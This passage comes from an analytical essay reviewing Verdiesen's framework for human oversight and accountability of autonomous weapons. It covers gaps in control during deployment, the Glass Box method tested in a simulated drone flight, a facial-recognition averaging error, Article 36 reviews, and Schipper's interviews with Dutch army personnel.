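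It is also unclear that these gaps in control create gaps in accountability. The team links the empty block 5 to the socio-technical accountability gap, but an operator who can't intervene in an attack may still be able to interpret the drone's records the next day. They link the empty block 2 to the governance accountability gap, but a court can demand an explanation even if nobody supervised the attack. They argue that if no independent institution monitors the weapon, nobody outside the military can confirm soldiers' reports. This is a serious problem when the only evidence is what soldiers remember and choose to write down, but less serious when the weapon keeps reliable records that outsiders can examine.

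Few researchers have tested or challenged the framework in print. Schipper (2025), in *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis on the Dutch army, also found weaknesses in blocks 2 and 5, and added block 7, because requirements people set in advance may not hold up in unfamiliar conditions. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), which is not about Verdiesen's framework, identifies a similar weakness in the Pentagon's rules for acquiring software, which contain no fixed check, before a programme enters its execution phase, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible. The controls before deployment may therefore need as much attention as those during it. Verdiesen sought feedback from academic, military and industry experts while designing the framework, but acknowledges that it still needs validation with a structured scientific method.

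### Is the gap specific to autonomous weapons?

Block 2 is just as empty for conventional weapons. The team found no process to fill it before they considered autonomy, and the targeting process is no more independent when a pilot drops the bomb. They also cite Philip Alston, who warned of an "accountability vacuum" in a 2010 UN report on targeted killings. He complained that states did not disclose their safeguards or how they investigated wrongful killings, and his definition of targeted killing covers any weapon.

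Autonomy may still make the lack of independent oversight more harmful. Investigators of a conventional strike can ask the pilot what they saw and why they fired, whereas the commander of an autonomous strike may know only which criteria the weapon had.

The contrast in block 5 is also smaller than it appears, because humans cannot control most conventional weapons after a forward air controller releases them either, though someone has normally chosen the particular target.

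None of this justifies accepting the gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the idea that accountability gaps are inevitable for mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them. On that view, independent oversight would be worth having for all weapons, and the arrival of autonomous weapons is an opportunity to introduce it.

### Could anyone supervise a weapon during combat?

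Whether independent supervision is feasible depends on what "during deployment" means. In the grid's governance layer, it refers to a mission, which can last for months. In the technical layer, it refers to the use of a single weapon, which may be over in seconds.

An outside institution could do little about a single attack. One example in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) is the US Marine Corps' Bullfrog system, which detects aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Nobody could consult an independent inspector before each shot. Under Verdiesen's definition, no human can stop an autonomous weapon's attack after launch, so an inspector could only watch it.

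Supervising a whole mission is more realistic. An inspector could receive daily data on the strikes, compare them with the rules of engagement and report any breach before the next launch. Secrecy need not rule this out, because democracies already have oversight bodies that receive classified operational material, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out.

It is harder to decide how much power to give the inspector. An inspector who could halt further launches would share in command and would also need to answer to a forum. If the inspector could only report, responsibility would stay with the commander, but the inspector would be easier to ignore. Verdiesen and colleagues did not settle this in 2020, but they listed a monitoring process in block 2 as one option for future research, alongside new mechanisms in blocks 5 and 8.

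An inspector could also fill the block in Verdiesen's grid without overseeing much. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, argue that existing human oversight of AI-enabled targeting satisfies requirements in name only. They blame incentives, political resistance to accountability and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Their diagnosis supports Verdiesen's emphasis on institutions, but it also exposes a limit of her grid, which shows whether an oversight instrument exists but not whether it works.

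### Does the law already hold commanders to account?

In 2015, the Dutch councils AIV and CAVV predicted that accountability would shift to the commander who decides to deploy the weapon, and perhaps also to the person who activates it, so they did not expect an accountability gap. Their prediction covered the next ten years, which have now passed, but they assumed, as Verdiesen does, that humans would still decide on deployment. They thought a true gap could arise only with weapons that adapt by themselves and attack targets that no human had programmed or anticipated.

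The councils based this on the commander's own decision. Under Dutch law, commanders can be liable for a war crime if they knowingly accept a substantial risk that deploying a weapon will lead to one. A commander might do so by using the weapon in a type of situation it wasn't developed for, or by leaving it to badly trained operators. The councils also held that a long interval between activation and attack is a reason for restraint, and that commanders can't use it as an excuse. They did not rely on command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A weapon is not a subordinate, and a commander can't be at fault for failing to punish it. *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 paper, nevertheless proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control.

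This legal protection is incomplete. According to most scholars, the statute of the International Criminal Court excludes this kind of recklessness, and the councils conceded that this would leave a gap at the court, though not in national law. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* adds that, because of its speed, an autonomous system may produce no information that could warn a commander before it does harm. Command responsibility then helps little, because it depends on what the commander knew or should have known.

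The state may still be responsible when no individual is guilty, since this doesn't require proof that the state intended the harm. In their second report, AIV and CAVV also suggested strict liability for technical defects and design flaws. A state would then be responsible for the damage even if it had taken every precaution, but this would require a new treaty.

These rules mostly concern who is guilty or who must pay, and a commander can be liable for a reckless strike that no prosecutor ever hears about. The councils set political accountability aside in their 2015 report because they thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to change it. The law therefore addresses part of Verdiesen's worry, but it doesn't ensure that parliaments and courts get the information they need. Dutch prosecutors receive a report after each use of a weapon, so in the Netherlands the more pressing question is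 whether they can check it.

Wood (2026) raises a more fundamental challenge in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He argues that limits set before deployment can keep a weapon under meaningful human control even when nobody can reach it. He compares it to an office thermostat that its owner can adjust only in the morning. If the owner forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is visiting, and the room is too cold for him, the owner is at fault, but the thermostat was still under control. Wood is not replying to Verdiesen, but if he is right, block 5 could be empty without anyone escaping responsibility. However, he assumes that states and soldiers act in good faith. Independent oversight is needed most when they don't, so his argument gives much less reason to dismiss the gap in block 2.

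## Can her form of oversight be put into practice?

Verdiesen proposes to fill the two gaps during deployment with the Glass Box framework, a method that turns values into requirements on a system's inputs and outputs, which can be checked without looking inside the system. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the framework for AI systems in general, and its main example is a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages.

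### From a value to a checkable rule

In the first stage, interpretation, the people concerned agree on what a value such as fairness means in a particular setting. Fairness in mortgage lending might mean a reasonable split of risk between bank and customer, similar treatment of similar customers, or a policy that doesn't change overnight. They then turn each meaning into norms, such as a rule that the bank must grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. Each step has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, granting such mortgages counts as fair treatment at this bank. The lowest level contains requirements on the system's inputs and outputs. To protect privacy, for instance, the bank could give the system only the information that customers already give the tax agency.

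In the second stage, observation, someone checks whether the system meets these requirements. They don't need to know how it reaches its decisions, so the same checks work for a neural network and a hand-written program. An auditor can check the 30% rule from a single application, but checking that similar customers get similar decisions takes data on many customers and a definition of "similar", which can introduce its own biases.

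A system can pass every check and still treat people unfairly if the norms capture fairness badly. Aler Tubella and colleagues don't claim to have found the right norms for mortgages. Their method is useful because it requires people to write down how they interpret a value, so others can dispute it.

Verdiesen extends the method to the people around the machine. Her norms can require operators to check the weather, obtain authorisation or review the data a drone brings back. She wants everyone involved in a deployment, including the operators and ideally lawyers, to help write the norms and to update them whenever the context changes. She adds a third stage, review, in which a forum holds an actor to account and its findings inform the norms for the next deployment. Interpretation happens before deployment, observation during it and review afterwards, so each stage covers one column of her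 grid.

### Why the weapon stays a black box

Verdiesen treats the weapon as a black box, whose internal logic nobody can inspect. She does so partly because manufacturers often keep their software secret, and because the people who have to follow the monitoring often lack the technical background to understand it. She also wanted a method that would work with any type of AI.

The point about technical background is persuasive. A judge or a member of parliament can understand a map with a flight path drawn on it, but not the inner workings of a neural network. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason, because a defence ministry is a powerful customer. In Schipper's study of the Dutch army, one interviewee said they would not buy or use a system if its makers couldn't clearly show that it was explainable or traceable.

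Weapon designs are also often classified, and the black box only partly solves this problem. Auditors wouldn't need the source code, but they would need the requirements, which can be just as sensitive. An enemy who knew exactly what a drone treats as a threat could hide from it or trick it into attacking civilians. Auditors with security clearance could see the requirements, but the public probably couldn't, and the method would then lose much of the openness that makes it attractive for mortgages.

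When Verdiesen maps the Glass Box onto her grid, the black box lines up with block 5, where operators should have ongoing control. Her method checks what happens around this block but gives operators no additional control.

### A simulated surveillance flight

Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021), in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, applied the method to an autonomous military surveillance drone. Verdiesen explains in her thesis that the drone is unarmed because some of the researchers were uncomfortable working on a weapon. The drone must obey three norms: stay within its area of operation, keep out of a restricted operating zone, and avoid an area with an electronic warfare threat, where an enemy could disrupt its electronics. To check whether it obeyed these norms, people need the GPS coordinates of the three areas and the path the drone flew.

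The team modelled the procedures before and after the flight as Coloured Petri Nets. A Petri net is a diagram of states and events. Tokens sit on the states, and an event can happen only when the right tokens are in place, after which it moves them to the next states. In a coloured net, the tokens also carry data. Engineers have used these nets for decades to model factories and computer networks, where some processes run at the same time and others have to wait. The team drew on conversations with experts at the Dutch Ministry of Defence and on a US Army drone manual.

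Before the flight, the planners check that they have a map and that the weather is suitable. If they have no map they request one, and in bad weather they replan the mission. They then check the three norms and request any missing information, such as the boundaries of the area of operation. Once everything is in place, the next steps in the model are the flight path and then approval. If the mission isn't approved, the planners must resolve whatever prevented approval before they continue. After approval they request a drone, which returns to a shared pool when the mission is over.

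After the flight, people compare it with the three norms and, in parallel, with the planned path. They record both compliance and violations in a debrief report, which they can use to improve the next mission.

The model leaves out the flight. The team assumed that nobody could contact the drone in the air because of a communications failure, electronic warfare or an unprepared operator.

Verdiesen and colleagues conclude that people can set criteria before a flight and evaluate them afterwards. This result is modest, since they based much of the model on how armed forces already plan and evaluate drone missions. They call the model a toy example, but also write that such a process can be designed to "guarantee human oversight", which is far too strong a claim. Neither the article nor the thesis reports any figures from the simulation, such as how many violations the debrief caught.

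The simulation also does not close either gap in the deployment phase. Verdiesen puts the coordinates of the three areas in block 2 of her grid and the flight-path check in block 8. Both blocks belong to the deployment phase, but people supply the coordinates before take-off and check the path after landing. During the flight, no institution oversees the drone and no operator controls it. Verdiesen acknowledges that nobody could detect a violation or intervene in that time.

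Even without contact, software on board could check the drone's position against the permitted area during flight and turn the drone back at the boundary. This would fit the original Glass Box, which can monitor a system's inputs and outputs while the system runs. It would strengthen block 8, but blocks 2 and 5 would stay empty because it would not add any human supervision.

The check after landing also needs a reliable record of the flight. If the record comes from the drone's own GPS receiver, jamming could corrupt it, so the record might be least reliable when the drone has strayed into the electronic warfare threat.

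The three norms are about the easiest the team could have chosen, because a drone is either inside a line on a map or outside it. They came from existing military practice rather than a discussion of values. In 2021 the team was setting up an expert panel to supply values for the model. Verdiesen later asked experts which values mattered in her road-clearing scenario, but she never turned their answers, such as proportionality and explainability, into norms for the drone. She is convinced that this is possible, but says researchers still need to find out to what extent. The method's most important step, turning a contested value into a checkable requirement, therefore remains untested for military drones.

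Her thesis also gives a confused picture of who is accountable. She names the drone as the actor and the mission debrief as the forum, but a drone can't justify its conduct or face consequences. The 2021 article gives better examples of actors, namely a person, an organisation and an institution. The person who approved the flight is an obvious candidate, since the model already includes an approval step. The debrief is a doubtful forum too, unless the people conducting it have the power to pass judgement.

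Verdiesen did not formally verify the model, but she suggests a software tool that could do so by checking every state the model can reach. It could show, for instance, whether a drone could ever take off without approval. Alternatively, an independent researcher could ask drone experts whether the model matches real missions. She writes that she ran out of time to validate either the simulation or the wider framework. She also concedes that the model omits some steps of real missions and that she applied her ideas only to aerial systems in a tactical setting. Operational or strategic decisions might raise different oversight problems.

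### An error hidden in an average

Verdiesen's example of the review stage starts from option D in her expert study, an automatic attack on three people whom facial recognition has identified with 99% confidence. The Ministry of Defence reviews the attack afterwards and finds that the software had identified one person with 97% confidence and the other two with 100%. The average is 99%, so the group met the criterion but one of the individuals did not.

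A third-party audit committee then examines the technical requirements and finds that the software applied the threshold to the group's average. Verdiesen doesn't say exactly who must then correct the requirement and modify the weapon. She does list the ministry and the weapon's suppliers among those involved, so presumably the ministry would change the requirement and the suppliers would change the software. An Article 36 committee reviews the modified weapon before it is deployed again.

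An average becomes a weaker safeguard as the group grows. If everyone else scores 100%, one person's score can fall to 97% in a group of three, or 90% in a group of ten, and the average will still be 99%. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the expected number of misidentified people is 0.03 both for Verdiesen's trio and for three people who each score 99%, but in her example one person bears the whole risk. Whether each person is entitled to a separate check is a moral question, so averaging isn't simply a programming mistake. The people who wrote the norm should have settled that question during interpretation, and the case shows why norms need precise wording.

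The example gives less support to treating the weapon as a black box. Someone who saw only the drone's behaviour would know only that it had attacked three people. The ministry can find the error only because the weapon recorded a separate score for each face, and the auditors explain it by studying the technical requirements. Reviewers therefore need some records from inside the weapon, and its designers have to decide in advance what it will store. Even then, the review takes place after the attack, so it can prevent later mistakes but cannot save the person with the 97% score if he was a farmer.

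To organise this feedback, Verdiesen borrows a framework that Gigler and colleagues published in 2014, drawing on the World Bank's experience with feedback from citizens. It covers the purpose of the feedback, the people involved, the process, the tools and the environment. The original framework distinguishes complaints, suggestions, monitoring and satisfaction, but Verdiesen drops these categories because they are meant for feedback from users or customers. She considers only information on whether the weapon met the criteria set before deployment. Complaints might have been worth keeping, since local people may be the first to know that a strike has killed the wrong person. She wants review committees to include campaign groups and citizens' representatives, though she doesn't count these groups as forums. She also calls this example a toy, and says the feedback framework still needs validation.

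### Article 36 reviews and her policy recommendations

States normally conduct an Article 36 review when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. Verdiesen wants them to review autonomous weapons more often, and wants review committees to act on what forums find after a deployment. When she wrote her thesis, at least nine countries had a review procedure, including the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, but they organised it differently. The United States had a separate approval process for autonomous weapons, run by a committee of senior officials. The Netherlands used a three-step process in which a working group carried out the actual review. Verdiesen recommends that states draft an international standard for these reviews and share best practices.

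More frequent reviews make sense for weapons whose software changes after purchase. It is less clear that a legal review committee should be in charge of acting on all the feedback. The committee judges whether a weapon is lawful, but a parliament or an auditor may want changes to a lawful weapon. The Dutch committee isn't independent, so the last check before redeployment would be internal. A common standard could require independent members, but states seem unlikely to agree to one after the talks of November 2026.

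She also recommends reforming military control instruments, mainly those that govern how people interact with a weapon during deployment. This could involve training personnel to deploy autonomous weapons responsibly, creating new institutions and using Value-Sensitive Design in military engineering. She doesn't specify which instruments should change or how. Elsewhere in the thesis she calls it crucial to add a governance instrument to block 2, but in her recommendations she says only that new institutions "might" follow. The recommendations also don't make clear that the lack of independent oversight during deployment is one of her main findings.

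Finally, she recommends that governments use value deliberation in other areas of local and national policy. Her own expert study is weak evidence for this. She concedes that the method won't bring supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to a mutual understanding, its original aim, but she thinks it can make their discussion more balanced. It may work better on less polarised questions.

### What Dutch practitioners said

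In a 2025 master's thesis at Radboud University, Schipper examined whether Verdiesen's framework and the Glass Box could work in the Royal Netherlands Army. The thesis draws on three policy documents and eleven semi-structured interviews, using data collected in April and May 2025. The interviewees were four operational commanders, two policymakers, two legal advisers, two military AI specialists and a Ukrainian drone commander, whose contribution came from a related study. Schipper grouped their answers by theme, starting with the three layers of Verdiesen's grid and adding themes that emerged from the interviews.

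Schipper found that the army takes the law of armed conflict seriously, but that autonomous weapons create problems before, during and after use. Before use, thorough Article 36 reviews may not be feasible. A legal expert said it was still unclear which parts of the software the ministry would need to see. Reviewers also have to know when and how soldiers will use a weapon, which the ministry had not yet worked out for autonomous weapons.

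During use, the main problem is that the targeting process relies on human judgement, for example about how much harm to civilians a target justifies. One interviewee said that a commander would accept more collateral damage for a very important target than for a minor one, and that a device could not make this assessment. A military programmer pointed out that nobody can test for what they don't expect, such as a completely new type of tank. Schipper found that autonomous weapons also weaken accountability in the review process after use.

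Schipper concludes that Verdiesen's framework is useful for diagnosing gaps in oversight but doesn't prescribe ways to close them. The Glass Box helps by turning norms into behaviour that people can check, but it works less well for distinction, proportionality and necessity, which depend on judging a situation. This fits the drone simulation, whose norms required no such judgement. Schipper also argues that the army needs to open the black box, test and evaluate its systems continuously, manage their data well and work closely with industry. If that is right, outside observation can supplement technical inspection but can't replace it.

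Schipper's interviews are useful evidence of how Dutch practitioners see the problem, but they took place while the army was still adapting to autonomous weapons, and Schipper did not observe anyone using the framework in an operation. A single researcher conducted the study, and the grid shaped both the interview questions and the analysis, which made it easier to find problems that fit the grid. Eleven interviews about one army also can't show how common these views are, and Schipper does not claim that the findings generalise statistically.

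A real trial could begin with an existing system. The Dutch defence ministry already uses AI in image processing and air defence, according to TU Delft. Researchers could use an air defence system that stays in contact with its crew to study monitoring during operation, which Verdiesen left for future work. They could plant known violations in an exercise and count how many the crew notice, how many appear in the records and how many an outside reviewer finds.
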